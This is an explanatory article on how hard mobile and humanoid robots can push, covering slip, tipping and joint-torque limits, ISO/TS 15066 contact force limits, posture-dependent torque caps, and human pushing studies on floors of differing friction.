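# How Hard Mobile Robots Can Push: Traction, Body Weight, Bracing and the Combined Force of Several Robots

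## How a robot standing on a floor pushes sideways

A mobile robot moves on legs or wheels, while a factory arm is bolted to the ground. The robot's horizontal push is the sideways force it can exert on a door, a box, a piece of furniture or a person. A force of 10 newtons (N) is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour. How hard a bolted arm can push depends mostly on the strength of its motors and gears. A robot standing on the floor also needs something to hold it in place while it pushes, or it will slide or fall.

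The difference matters for household humanoids, which have two arms and two legs and work close to people. A designer can cap the force of their motors to keep contact harmless. The cap's effect on how hard the robot can push depends on what was already limiting the push.

### Grip

When a humanoid robot pushes on a wardrobe with both palms, the wardrobe pushes back on them just as hard, by Newton's third law. Without friction from the floor, the robot would slide backwards. Friction prevents this by pushing the soles of its feet forward. As long as the robot stands still, the forward force on its soles equals the backward force on its palms, so it cannot sustain a push greater than the maximum friction force from the floor.

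The same is true of people. In *Horizontal Static Forces Exerted by Men Standing in Common Working Positions*, a study for the US Air Force, Kroemer and Robinson (1971) had 28 men push against an instrumented panel while standing on floors of differing slipperiness. They reasoned that a man on a flat floor probably pushes only as hard as he can without losing his footing, so the reading depends more on the floor than on his strength.

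Two quantities fix how much the floor can return. One is the force pressing the soles onto the floor. On level ground, with a purely horizontal push, this is the robot's weight, which is its mass in kilograms times 9.81. The other is the friction coefficient, written μ, the largest sideways force the contact can carry divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. Multiplying the two gives the slip limit, the push at which the feet begin to slide:

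slip limit = μ × weight

This is the maximum friction force. When the push is smaller, friction matches it. Kroemer and Robinson worked with friction coefficients of about 0.3 (leather on stainless steel), 0.6 (leather on linoleum) and 1 (a soft rubber mat), a range wide enough for the examples here.

The same law applies to the wardrobe. *Legged Robots for Object Manipulation* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition for sliding an object across a flat floor: the push must at least equal the object's weight times the friction coefficient under it. So a robot whose soles grip no better than the wardrobe's base can slide the wardrobe only if the robot is heavier. This condition doesn't apply to a load on wheels, which rolls instead of sliding. *ForPC* (2026), a paper on cart pushing, cites a humanoid that pushed a cart with a payload of up to 290 kg, but that mass gives little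 idea of how much force the robot's hands exerted.

A person who heaves upward on an object while pushing it presses their feet harder into the floor, which gives them more grip. Kroemer and Robinson found that the load on the floor exceeded body weight in every condition they tested, and attributed this to the upward heave. A robot could do the same. At μ = 0.6, an upward heave of 100 N would raise its slip limit by 60 N, provided the wardrobe stayed on the ground. The figures below are for a level push.

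### Balance

A robot with good grip can still fall over. The wardrobe pushes it backwards at hand height while the floor pushes it forwards at foot height, and together these forces turn the body backwards about the heels. The turning effect of a force is called torque. It equals the force multiplied by the distance between the pivot and the line along which the force acts, and is measured in newton-metres (N·m). A 100 N push with the hands one metre above the floor produces a torque of 100 N·m about the heels.

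Weight resists the turn. For this purpose all of it acts at a single point, the centre of mass, which is the average position of the robot's mass. The further ahead of the heels that point lies, the more torque the weight supplies against a backward fall. Setting the two torques equal gives the tipping limit:

tipping limit = weight × (distance of the centre of mass ahead of the heels) ÷ (height of the hands)

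The same rule applies to wheeled robots, with the wheels acting as the heels. Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues (2021), in *The Design of Stretch*, derived it for Stretch, a slender 23 kg household robot with a telescoping arm. Allowing for its three-wheeled base, they put its sideways tipping limit at 23.68 N·m divided by the height of the arm, or about 24 N with the arm a metre up and 47 N at half a metre. They also used the balance of torques to calculate how much weight hanging from the outstretched arm would start to tip Stretch. They calculated 3.47 kg, and the average of five measurements was 3.46 kg.

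Engineers often track how close a robot is to tipping by its centre of pressure, the average position of the floor's upward force on the feet, weighted by the load at each point. *Can I lift it?* (2020) describes a direct way to measure this, in which a small humanoid called Nao stands on a plate with load cells beneath it and the weighted average is calculated from their readings. When a robot stands still and pushes nothing, its centre of pressure lies directly below its centre of mass. As it pushes, the load moves towards the heels. Once the centre of pressure reaches the back edge of the feet, it can move no further, and any extra push tips the robot.

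This is why a robot, like a person, leans into a heavy object. In *PushMimic*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) balance the torques about the centre of pressure to find how far forward a humanoid must lean. On level ground their result is the tipping formula rearranged: the centre of mass must be ahead of the centre of pressure by the push times the hand height, divided by the robot's weight. They then trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and had it push a box on a treadmill tilted at 10 degrees. As they loaded the box from 10 to 19 kg, the robot leaned its torso further forward, although the controller received no measurement of the box's mass. But a robot whose centre of mass is past its toes depends on the object to hold it up, and will have to step quickly if the object gives way.

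The wardrobe can tip too, for the same reason, so pushing low makes both the robot and the wardrobe less likely to tip. *Optimization-based Posture Generation for Whole-body Contact Motion by Contact Point Search* (2025) describes a 20 kg shelf on a high-friction floor that fell when the humanoid HRP-2 pushed it with its hands. When HRP-2 pushed with its knees, at 100 N each, the shelf moved without toppling.

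### Joints, and the rule that the smallest limit governs

The remaining limit is the familiar one. Every joint has a highest torque, which either the hardware or the software sets, and this torque reaches the hand through the length of the limb:

joint limit = highest joint torque ÷ (distance from the joint to the line of the push)

If a robot's shoulder can produce 40 N·m of torque and the line of the push passes 0.4 m from the shoulder, the hand can push with up to 100 N. A real arm has several joints, and the first to reach its torque limit determines the maximum push.

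A robot that keeps its balance during a push may still overload a joint. *HULK* (2026), a paper on humanoids that handle heavy loads, acknowledges that its planner uses a simplified model of the body and does not check each joint, so a well-balanced plan may still require more than some joint can deliver. A push must therefore stay within every limit at once. In *Stability of Surface Contacts for Humanoid Robots*, Caron, Pham and Nakamura (2015) formally define a foot as staying put only if the sideways force is within the friction limit, the centre of pressure is inside the sole and the joint torques are within their limits. They also include a condition on twisting, because a foot can pivot on the spot. A one-handed push well off to one side might violate the twisting condition first, but a straight push with both hands mostly avoids this.

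The largest push a robot can hold is therefore the smallest of its slip, tipping and joint limits, and raising either of the other two does not increase it.

A 60 kg robot weighs 589 N. Its feet slip at a push of 353 N on a floor with μ = 0.6, and at 177 N on one with μ = 0.3. If its hands are 1.0 m above the floor and its centre of mass is 0.3 m ahead of its heels, as it might be with one foot forward or the body leaning, it tips backwards at 177 N. A push of 100 N moves its centre of pressure back 17 cm, which leaves 13 cm before it reaches the heels, and a push of 177 N moves it the full 30 cm. The table adds a lower hand position and two made-up joint limits, one weak and one strong.

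| Floor and hand height | Slip limit | Tipping limit | Largest push, joint limit 100 N | Largest push, joint limit 400 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.6, hands at 1.0 m | 353 N | 177 N | 100 N | 177 N |
| μ = 0.3, hands at 1.0 m | 177 N | 177 N | 100 N | 177 N |
| μ = 0.6, hands at 0.7 m | 353 N | 252 N | 100 N | 252 N |
| μ = 0.3, hands at 0.7 m | 177 N | 252 N | 100 N | 177 N |

Stronger motors don't change the force at which the robot slips or tips, so joints four times as strong give this robot at most two and a half times the push, and less than twice on the slippery floor. With the weak joints, neither the floor nor the posture affects how hard the robot can push, because the motors reach their limit before it slips or tips.

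Adding weight raises the slip and tipping limits in equal proportion, so it doesn't change which one the robot reaches first. The robot slips first if μ is smaller than the horizontal distance from the heels forward to the centre of mass divided by the height of the hands, and tips first if μ is larger. In the example, this ratio is 0.3 with the hands at 1.0 m, so the robot slips and tips at the same push on the μ = 0.3 floor.

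Weak motors can also lower the tipping limit in practice. Shifting the load to the heels takes torque at the ankles, and Zhuang and colleagues had to train their controller to keep the G1's ankles away from their maximum torque. The robot could therefore reach 177 N only if its ankle motors were strong enough.

### Pushes that last and blows that do not

All of these limits apply to a push that the robot holds. Safety engineers call this sustained, or quasi-static, contact, and they worry about a person being trapped against something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes it from transient contact, which is a brief blow, by whether the body part is clamped or free to recoil. ISO's specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It does not apply to household machines, though ISO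 suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, point out that the specification defines the two kinds of contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil, but adds duration in another. A robot that strikes a trapped hand and immediately backs off doesn't properly fit either definition. Duration is the distinction that matters for the mechanics of pushing.

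The force of a blow comes from the arm's moving mass and depends little on the floor. In the specification's model, as Kirschner and colleagues describe it, the peak force equals the closing speed times the square root of the combined effective mass times the stiffness of the body part. The specification takes the robot's effective mass to be half the mass of its moving links plus any load, an estimate they consider simplified and inaccurate. For a person's back, it assumes an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 N per millimetre. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, moving at half a metre per second, would then strike with about 178 N. That is as much as the 60 kg robot can sustain with its hands at 1.0 m, and the arm could strike this hard even on ice. Traction and balance are therefore not useful for estimating the force of such blows, and the comparisons that follow concern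 sustained pushes unless otherwise stated.

### Two views of what bounds the push

So far we have assumed that the robot stands on an open floor with nothing to brace against. If it can set a foot against a wall or a step, that surface supplies the reaction force directly, and slipping no longer limits how hard it can push. When several robots push together, each has its own grip and balance, but they may not all be able to apply their full force to the same object at once.

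One view is that limiting a robot's joint motors is enough to limit how hard it can push. A hand cannot push harder than its motors allow, so the limit should hold on any floor and in any posture. The opposing view is that weight and traction already limit the push. A light robot on an ordinary floor will slide or topple when it pushes with modest force, however strong its motors are, so a motor limit above that force would change nothing.

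Which view is closer to the truth depends first on which limit real robots reach first, which has to be measured. It also depends on how much bracing adds, because a robot that can easily find a wall or a step to brace against is no longer limited by the grip of its feet. The last question is whether the pushes of several robots add up. This question is difficult for both views, because motor strength and weight each limit only one robot at a time.

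## The view that limits on the joints are enough

A cap on joint torque is attractive for a robot that works in a kitchen among people, because it doesn't depend on the robot's perception or judgement. Cameras can miss a child behind a door, and control software can misclassify a forearm as a cushion, but the motors are still too weak to exceed the cap. The designer can also set the cap without knowing anything about the house.

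The force that people can tolerate is also enough for useful work. ISO permits a sustained force of 110 N on the abdomen, about the weight of 11 kg. A robot arm that can just hold a 5 kg bag of shopping at full stretch can push with about 50 N at that reach. A designer can therefore hope to build a robot that is strong enough for housework but too weak to hurt anyone it leans on. Factory safety engineers have used this reasoning for a decade and have a procedure for applying it.

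### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting is a safety method that allows contact between a robot and a person but keeps the force and pressure below set values. ISO published these values in ISO/TS 15066. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that they apply to both intended and accidental contact.

An engineer first lists which parts of the robot could touch which parts of a person, and whether a wall or a table could trap the person there. For each contact, the engineer looks up the maximum force and pressure for that body region in ISO's tables. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so it matters when the robot has a narrow edge. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives the limits for the face as 65 N and 110 N per square centimetre. A 60 N push on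 the face would satisfy the force limit, but through an edge that touches only half a square centimetre of skin, it would produce 120 N per square centimetre and exceed the pressure limit.

These limits apply to sustained contact. ISO permits at least twice as much for contact shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates a short load better. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain this in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, where they review how ISO derived the limits.

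For brief blows, the engineer next works out how fast the robot may move. ISO treats the body part as a spring, which stores energy as the robot compresses it:

permitted energy = (permitted force)² ÷ (2 × stiffness)

A chest with a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and a limit of 280 N for a brief blow may absorb about 1.6 joules, the energy of a one-kilogram bag of flour after a fall of 16 cm. The permitted speed is the one that stores exactly this energy, and it follows from the earlier formula for the force of a blow:

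permitted speed = permitted force ÷ √(combined mass × stiffness)

The combined mass is the product of the effective masses of the robot and the body part, divided by their sum. The table shows ISO's values for three body regions, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The limits for a brief blow are twice those for sustained contact, and the last column applies the formula to an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg.

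| Body region | Sustained force | Brief blow | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed of a 4 kg arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.15 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.42 m/s |

The hand allows the highest speed, although it is the stiffest of the three, because it is light and the blow knocks it away. If it lies flat on a table and cannot recoil, the effective mass in the collision is the full 4 kg of the robot arm. With the sustained limit of 140 N, the permitted speed then falls to about 0.26 m/s.

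In a sustained push, the force depends on the motors' torque rather than the robot's speed, so capping that torque is the obvious way to keep the force within the limit.

Finally, the engineer tests the robot by running it into an instrument that takes the place of the body part and records force against time. The curve usually has a sharp peak as the arm strikes, then levels off if the motors go on pressing. The engineer compares the peak with the limit for brief blows and the level part with the sustained limit. Because of the ambiguity that Kirschner and colleagues found in ISO's definitions, the limit for a hand that the robot traps and releases within half a second is 280 N on one reading and 140 N on the other.

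*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO sets these limits at the onset of pain. That is cautious, because pain usually begins well before injury. But Zanella and colleagues trace the sustained limits to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person felt pain. A household may include a toddler or a grandmother with brittle bones, and the study gives little idea of what either could bear.

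### Which standards apply to a household humanoid

According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, which covers the installation of industrial robots, includes these limits unchanged as its Annex M. European countries are now adopting the revision, and the foreword to the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), gives them until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

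In the same revision, ISO moved away from describing any robot as collaborative. The term now applies only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. Zanella and colleagues connect the change with a belief among users that a lightweight arm is safe by design. In a kitchen, a torque cap may limit a robot's push to 50 N, but if the robot is holding a knife, that is more than enough force to cause a serious wound.

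The factory standard, ISO (2025), doesn't apply in homes because it excludes places that the public or non-working adults can access. It also doesn't cover the mobility of a robot arm on a moving platform. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most other robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing, so they don't suit a machine on two legs.

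ISO is working on both gaps. Its standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014 and covers personal and commercial use. In June 2026 ISO listed a new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition takes account of the conditions for physical contact with people. A webinar page from the certification company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to it as a 2026 standard. But according to a guide for Robot Magazine, which Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised in September, none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids, including this one, had been published.

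ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must actively balance. The standard had reached committee draft by June 2026, and it covers only workplaces closed to the public and expressly excludes household robots. ZDNet Korea reported in *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects the standard to be published around May 2028. Another standard, ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was a working draft in April 2026, and its scope allows service robots to serve people of any age or ability.

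When the European Union's new Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, manufacturers will have no harmonised standard that fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid, according to Le Fil Robotique. China plans nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. In December 2026 its industry ministry was still asking the public whether to begin drafting them, and it allows 18 months for each draft, according to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026).

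### What makers say

Until standards for household humanoids exist, buyers depend largely on what manufacturers tell them. The best-known statement came from Elon Musk in August 2021, when he announced Tesla's humanoid at the company's AI Day. He said Tesla was designing it so that a person could run away from it and "most likely overpower it". Tesla had not yet built the robot, and Musk gave no limit on force or torque with the statement.

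Tesla also said at the event that the robot would weigh 57 kg, hold 4.5 kg with its arms extended and deadlift 68 kg. The first two figures support Musk's statement. A 4.5 kg load weighs 44 N, and most adults could push back against that. The deadlift figure is harder to reconcile with his statement, because a 68 kg load weighs 667 N.

1X, which sells a humanoid called NEO for homes, relies more on low mass and soft drives. It lists NEO's weight as about 30 kg. NEO's motors move the limbs by pulling on tendons, so a person can push a limb aside more easily than if it had stiff, high-ratio gears. The low mass and tendons should make accidental blows gentler, but NEO is still strong enough to lift about 70 kg, according to 1X.

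Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that compliance, the tendency of a joint to give way under load, was among the main themes in recent work on physical safety. A compliant joint spreads a blow over a longer time, which lowers the peak force. It makes less difference in a sustained push, because a spring transmits the motor's full force once it stops compressing.

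### How torque becomes force at the hand

Motors have torque limits, whereas ISO's tables give forces, so a designer needs to convert one into the other. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* reports this conversion for a KUKA robot that worked beside participants. The researchers set the robot's maximum torque to 25 N·m and placed it so that its lever arm was longest, 0.8 m, when it was nearest to the participant. Dividing the torque by that distance gives a collision force of 31.25 N, less than half the 65 N that ISO permits on the face.

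The force that a given joint torque produces depends heavily on how far the line of the push passes from the joint. If that distance had been 0.2 m instead of 0.8 m, the same 25 N·m would have produced 125 N. A humanoid changes these distances every time it moves its arm, and the distance at the elbow can shrink almost to zero.

Take an arm whose upper arm and forearm have the same length, l, and whose elbow bends by an angle φ from straight. The robot pushes along the straight line from its shoulder to its hand. Since this line passes through the shoulder, the push needs no torque there. The elbow lies to one side of the line, at a distance of l × sin(φ/2), so:

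force along the line = elbow torque ÷ (l × sin(φ/2))

As the arm straightens, the elbow moves closer to the line and the same torque produces more force. These are the results for an elbow that can exert 20 N·m, with l = 0.3 m:

| Bend of the elbow from straight | Distance from elbow to line of push | Force at the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 21 cm | 94 N |
| 60° | 15 cm | 133 N |
| 20° | 5.2 cm | 384 N |
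| 10° | 2.6 cm | 765 N |

With the elbow at a right angle, the arm stays below ISO's sustained limits for the chest and the abdomen. With the elbow bent only 20 degrees, it can exert well over twice the chest limit with the same motor and torque cap, so a limit on torque does not set a fixed limit on force. In the formula, the force grows without limit as the arm straightens, because a straight arm carries a push along its length without any torque from the elbow. In practice, the force stops rising when the arm's structure gives way or the robot slides or tips.

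Tesla's 2021 figures for its planned robot show the same effect in a pull. The robot could deadlift fifteen times as much as it could hold out in front on an extended arm. Holding a weight out in front takes a large torque at the shoulder for every newton. In a deadlift, the arms hang straight down and the load pulls along them, so the shoulders and elbows need hardly any torque. Pressing down on the robot's outstretched hand would therefore be a poor test of how hard it could pull or push along a straight arm.

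The high forces come only at the very end of the arm's reach. In this example, the hand travels only 9 mm between a bend of 20 degrees and fully straight, and a person who can step back will be out of range. But if the person's back is to a wall and the hand first touches their chest with the elbow at 30 degrees, the hand has 20 mm of travel left. At ISO's chest stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, the force would rise to about 510 N by the time the arm was straight, more than three times the permitted force, even with a modest cap on the elbow. The elbow can supply more force than the chest returns at every point on the way, so the motor never stalls. This estimate treats the chest as a linear spring, which is a crude model under that much load, and assumes that the robot's feet hold.

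### Lowering the cap or measuring the force

A better limit would account for posture. The robot measures the angle of each joint, so its controller can calculate how far the elbow lies from the line of the push and lower the torque cap as the arm straightens. To keep the example arm's push below 110 N, the controller would cap the torque at 23 N·m at a bend of 90 degrees, 5.7 N·m at 20 degrees and 2.9 N·m at 10 degrees.

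This is a sound answer to the straight-arm problem, but it makes the robot less useful. Holding a one-kilogram jug at the end of a horizontal forearm also takes 2.9 N·m at the elbow, not counting the forearm's own weight. A nearly straight arm with that cap could not hold out a full kettle. The controller could allow extra torque for the load, but it would need an estimate of the load's weight. If the estimate were too high, the arm could push with the excess torque.

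The controller also needs the location of the contact. The calculation assumes that the robot pushes with its hand. If the robot pins someone with the part of its forearm just below its elbow, the distances from the joints to the contact are different, and so is the safe torque.

Measuring the force directly avoids some of these difficulties. A sensor in the wrist measures the force the hand exerts however the elbow is bent, and the robot can stop pressing when the reading gets too high. But the sensor cannot detect contact further up the arm. To detect such contact, a designer can cover the rest of the body with pressure-sensitive skin, or have the robot estimate outside forces from the movements and torques of its joints.

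Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantWBC*, used such an estimate on a 70 kg humanoid and checked it against the true forces in about 242,000 samples. The median estimate was more than twice the true value for forces between 1 and 5 N, nearly right between 10 and 25 N, and about 20% too low above 100 N, where its direction was also off by 19 degrees. ISO's limits for the chest, abdomen and hands lie in the range where the estimate was too low. A robot that stopped at an estimated 110 N would typically be pressing with about 138 N. The researchers needed only a rough estimate to help the robot give way in the right direction. A designer could correct for a known error or leave a margin, but a safety limit would need a generous margin, because 20% is the median error and half the estimates would be lower still.

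### Limits in hardware and limits in software

A designer can fix a joint's highest torque when building it, and nobody can then raise that limit without taking the robot apart. The motor's size limits its torque, and the gears multiply that torque by a fixed ratio. With 20 to 1 gears, a motor that reaches 1 N·m gives the joint at most 20 N·m, less friction. A clutch that slips at a chosen torque can set a lower limit.

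A software limit is a number in the joint's controller, and it can be far below the joint's actual strength. The KUKA arm in the study was limited to 25 N·m, but it can carry 7 kg at a reach of 0.8 m, which takes about 55 N·m, so it is at least twice as strong as that setting. Any humanoid that can lift 70 kg and is also promised to have a gentle touch must likewise be limited to less than its full strength. A faulty update could raise the limit, and so could an intruder who gained control of the robot or an owner who wanted it to move a piano.

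The argument that a cap holds whatever the software does is therefore strongest for limits in hardware. ISO partly recognizes this argument. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for the robot itself, creates a separate class for very weak industrial robots reasonably judged to pose no significant hazard. The control systems of these robots usually need to meet only performance level b, the second lowest of five reliability grades.

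But a hardware limit such as a clutch slips at the same torque in every posture, even though the same torque produces more force as the arm straightens. To keep the example arm below 110 N even at a bend of 10 degrees, the designer would have to set the elbow clutch to 2.9 N·m, which would make the arm nearly useless at every other angle. Only software can adjust the limit to the posture, and an update or an intruder can change the software.

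A sensible design combines a hardware limit, set just above what the robot's heaviest task requires, with a separate safety controller that lowers the limit according to posture and contact. Ordinary updates cannot alter this controller, but it is less certain how well it would withstand a determined intruder. Performance levels grade how rarely a safety function fails, and one that almost never fails by accident may still be open to tampering. Sárosi found that researchers on humanoids had given much less attention to cybersecurity than to physical safety.

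### The torso, the hips and the legs

Even a perfect limit on the arms would not restrict most of the robot's strength. A humanoid can push with its hip, shoulder or knees, as HRP-2 did when it moved the shelf. It can also lock its arms nearly straight and lean or walk forward, so that the push comes from its legs and passes through its arms. The elbows then need little torque, so limiting their torque has almost no effect on the push.

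Designers cannot simply extend the arm limits to the legs. A walking robot stands on one leg at every step, and that leg must press on the floor with the robot's whole weight. For the 60 kg robot in the earlier example, that force is 589 N, more than four times what ISO permits on the chest. If no leg could press with more than 110 N, the robot could weigh no more than 11 kg.

The straight-arm formula also works for legs, with the hip in place of the shoulder and the foot in place of the hand. If the thigh and shin are each 0.4 m long and the knee is bent by 60 degrees, standing on one leg takes 118 N·m at the knee, about six times the elbow torque in the example. A robot that kept its knee straight would need far less torque, but it has to bend the knee to climb stairs, crouch or recover from a stumble.

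The legs also have to keep holding the robot up when something goes wrong. A factory arm can stop and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power may fall. According to ZDNet Korea, Franklin counts this among the new hazards that the standard for balancing robots has to address. A falling robot presses on whoever is beneath it with its weight, and limiting its motors does not reduce that force.

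A designer can make the whole body yield when something pushes on it. Each part of the robot is controlled as if a spring held it in its target position, so harder contact moves it further from that position. Do and colleagues point out that most earlier work with learned controllers gave this behaviour only to the hands or the upper body. One such system, GentleHumanoid, was trained with virtual springs of 5 to 250 N per metre. Even with the stiffest spring, the robot would have to aim 44 cm beyond the surface of a person's abdomen to press with 110 N.

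*CompliantWBC* extends the springs to the torso, pelvis, hips and knees. Do and colleagues trained their controller in simulation by applying forces all over the body, then compared it over 100 simulated trials with a stiff controller and with their own version of GentleHumanoid. Their controller completed 98% of the trials, GentleHumanoid 91%, and the stiff controller, which resisted every push, 59%. The legs and hips took up 31% of the extra effort caused by the pushes, compared with 14% under GentleHumanoid. When an operator pressed a board against the hand of the real 70 kg robot, the robot leaned its trunk back and shifted its weight instead of bracing its arm.

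These results suggest that a heavy humanoid can yield with its whole body and still keep its balance, which removes one objection to relying on the joints. However, they cover a person pushing the robot, and Do and colleagues did not measure how hard the robot presses on someone who cannot move. The springs alone would not limit that force. If the robot keeps walking towards a person against a wall, the target position of its hand moves forward with it, and a spring of 250 N per metre adds 25 N for each further 10 cm. The force keeps rising until the feet slip or the robot begins to tip, unless the controller has a separate rule to stop the walk, and that rule would again depend on detecting the contact.

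## The view that weight and traction already set the limit

Slipping and tipping stop a push without any sensor or software. An intruder who raises every torque cap in the robot can't change its weight or the floor's grip by doing so. Traction and weight also limit pushes that a cap on the arm motors does not, such as those from the hip, the knee or a locked arm, because the floor has to supply the reaction force for all of them.

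On this view, the most reliable way to limit how hard a robot can push is to make it light. The best evidence for this comes from people, whose legs can push much harder than their shoes can grip a slippery floor.

### How hard people push on slippery floors

In the US Air Force study, Kroemer and Robinson had 28 male students, who weighed 77.4 kg on average, push once in each of 13 conditions, in random order. In nine conditions, the men pushed without bracing in one of three ways (forwards with both hands, sideways with a shoulder, or backwards) on one of three floors. In the other four, they braced their feet against a footrest or a wall. Without bracing, each man chose the height of the panel he pushed and how far from it to stand, and the experimenters advised him to push so hard that he almost slipped. Each push lasted five seconds, and the score was the average force during the third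 second, so a brief shove did not count.

The table compares the average pushes with μ times the men's average body weight of 759 N.

| Floor | μ × weight | Forwards, both hands | Sideways, shoulder | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, μ about 0.3 | 228 N | 210 N | 200 N | 190 N |
| Linoleum, μ about 0.6 | 456 N | 300 N | 300 N | 310 N |
| Rubber mat, μ about 1 | 759 N | 460 N | 460 N | 590 N |

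On steel, the forward push came to about 93% of μ times body weight, and the way the men pushed made almost no difference. They were strong enough to push harder, since they pushed backwards with almost 2,400 N when they had a wall behind their feet. This is what the traction view predicts. Kroemer and Robinson concluded that friction, not muscular strength, limits the push on floors with μ up to about 0.6.

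The men used less of the available grip on the better floors, about 66% on linoleum and 61% on the rubber mat. Even these figures overstate the share they used, because heaving upward gave them extra grip. On the mat they seemed to stay well short of slipping. They wore a safety harness for the sideways and backward pushes but not for the forward one, and bent arms are a weak point in a forward push. When they pushed with their backs, they reached 78% of μ times body weight on the same mat. μ times body weight is therefore an upper limit that people come close to only when it is low.

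In Kroemer and Robinson's tests, body weight correlated most strongly with pushing force where the men depended on friction, as one would expect if weight acts through grip. For the forward push, the correlation was 0.70 on steel and 0.76 on linoleum, the two slipperier floors, but 0.51 on the mat and 0.34 with a footrest. Correlations on those two floors ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 overall, so weight accounted for between a third and nearly three fifths of the variation in push (the square of the correlation). They still concluded that body weight is not a practical predictor of how hard a man can push, which seems to go against the traction view.

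The disagreement is mostly about what the prediction is for. An employer trying to predict whether a particular worker can move a particular crate will not learn much from the worker's weight, because men of the same weight differ in skill and caution. The men in this study also differed little in weight, with a standard deviation of 11 kg. A 30 kg robot weighs less than half as much as their average, and a difference that large should matter more than differences in skill.

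### When the push exceeds μ times weight

An older experiment is harder to reconcile with the simple formula. In 1967 W. F. Fox had 100 young men push against a plywood board while standing on an aluminium floor, with friction coefficients between 0.26 and 0.50. Kroemer and Robinson report that the men's forward pushes averaged 500 N. Even at μ = 0.50, a 500 N push needs 1,000 N pressing the shoes onto the floor, which is the weight of a 102 kg man. Fox concluded that weight and friction alone do not indicate how hard people can push.

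The upward heave may account for much of the gap. Friction between a man's palms and the board limits how hard he can heave, but that friction grows with the push. Each increase in the push allows a stronger heave, which in turn allows a stronger push. The limit becomes:

slip limit with heaving = μ × weight ÷ (1 − μ × μ of the palms)

For a 77.4 kg man with μ = 0.5 under both his shoes and his palms, this gives 506 N, compared with 380 N for a level push. Fox's average is therefore possible at the upper end of his friction range but not at the lower end.

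A robot could also heave upwards on the object as it pushes. With μ = 0.6 at both its soles and its palms, the 60 kg robot in the earlier example could then push with 552 N before slipping, instead of 353 N. The heave also helps its balance, because the object presses down on the hands, well ahead of the heels. But reaching 552 N would take an upward force of 331 N, which would lift any object lighter than about 34 kg off the ground. With the palms 0.4 m in front of the shoulders, it would also take 132 N·m of shoulder torque. A 40 N·m torque cap would limit the upward force to 100 N and the forward push before slipping to 413 N, so capping arm torque helps limit the push even when the legs supply it.

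The balance of torques is also harder to apply to people. Kroemer and Robinson calculated the load on the floor from each man's weight, push and posture, but only 58% of the measured loads matched the calculation within the range of error. They inferred that the men were wedging themselves in and creating forces that the model left out. But they measured each man's position from the middle of his shoe, and this may explain part of the mismatch, because the centre of pressure can move several centimetres from there.

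### How much grip a household floor gives

The friction coefficient depends on both surfaces in contact, so a floor has no single value. In 1968 Tung Liu measured the friction between 19 floor materials and eight kinds of shoe sole, and Kroemer and Robinson published his results as an appendix. Liu put discs of sole material under a 5 kg sled, ran a cord from the sled over a pulley to a hanging can, and poured lead shot into the can until the sled moved. He then repeated the tests after brushing a mixture of oil and water onto most of the floors.

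More recent measurements cover stone and ceramic. In *What Makes a Floor Slippery?*, Sudoł, Małek and colleagues (2021) dragged rubber and leather sliders across six kinds of ceramic tile, dry and then wet with a detergent solution. *Comparative Analysis of Slip Resistance Test Methods for Granite Floors* gives similar measurements for granite. In *Development and validation of the TexCoMP model*, Kim (2026) tested four ceramic tiles with three types of shoe.

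| Floor and sole | Dry | Wet or soiled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnished oak, average of eight soles | 0.61 | 0.46 | Kroemer and Robinson |
| Smooth vinyl, average of eight soles | 0.75 | 0.51 | Kroemer and Robinson |
| Rubber tile, average of eight soles | 0.82 | 0.52 | Kroemer and Robinson |
| Ceramic tiles, rubber | 0.58–0.95 | 0.15–0.58 | Sudoł and colleagues |
| Ceramic tiles, leather | 0.59–0.73 | 0.26–0.44 | Sudoł and colleagues |
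| Polished granite, rubber | 0.57 | 0.39 | *Comparative Analysis of Slip Resistance Test Methods for Granite Floors* |
| Smoothest ceramic tile, shoes | 0.50 | 0.42 | Kim |
| Roughest ceramic tile, shoes | 0.65 | 0.58 | Kim |

Liu measured the friction at which a resting sled starts to move, which is the value that matters for a standing robot. The newer figures are for sliders already in motion. Friction usually drops a little once sliding begins, but in Liu's preliminary tests the two values were very close for most pairs.

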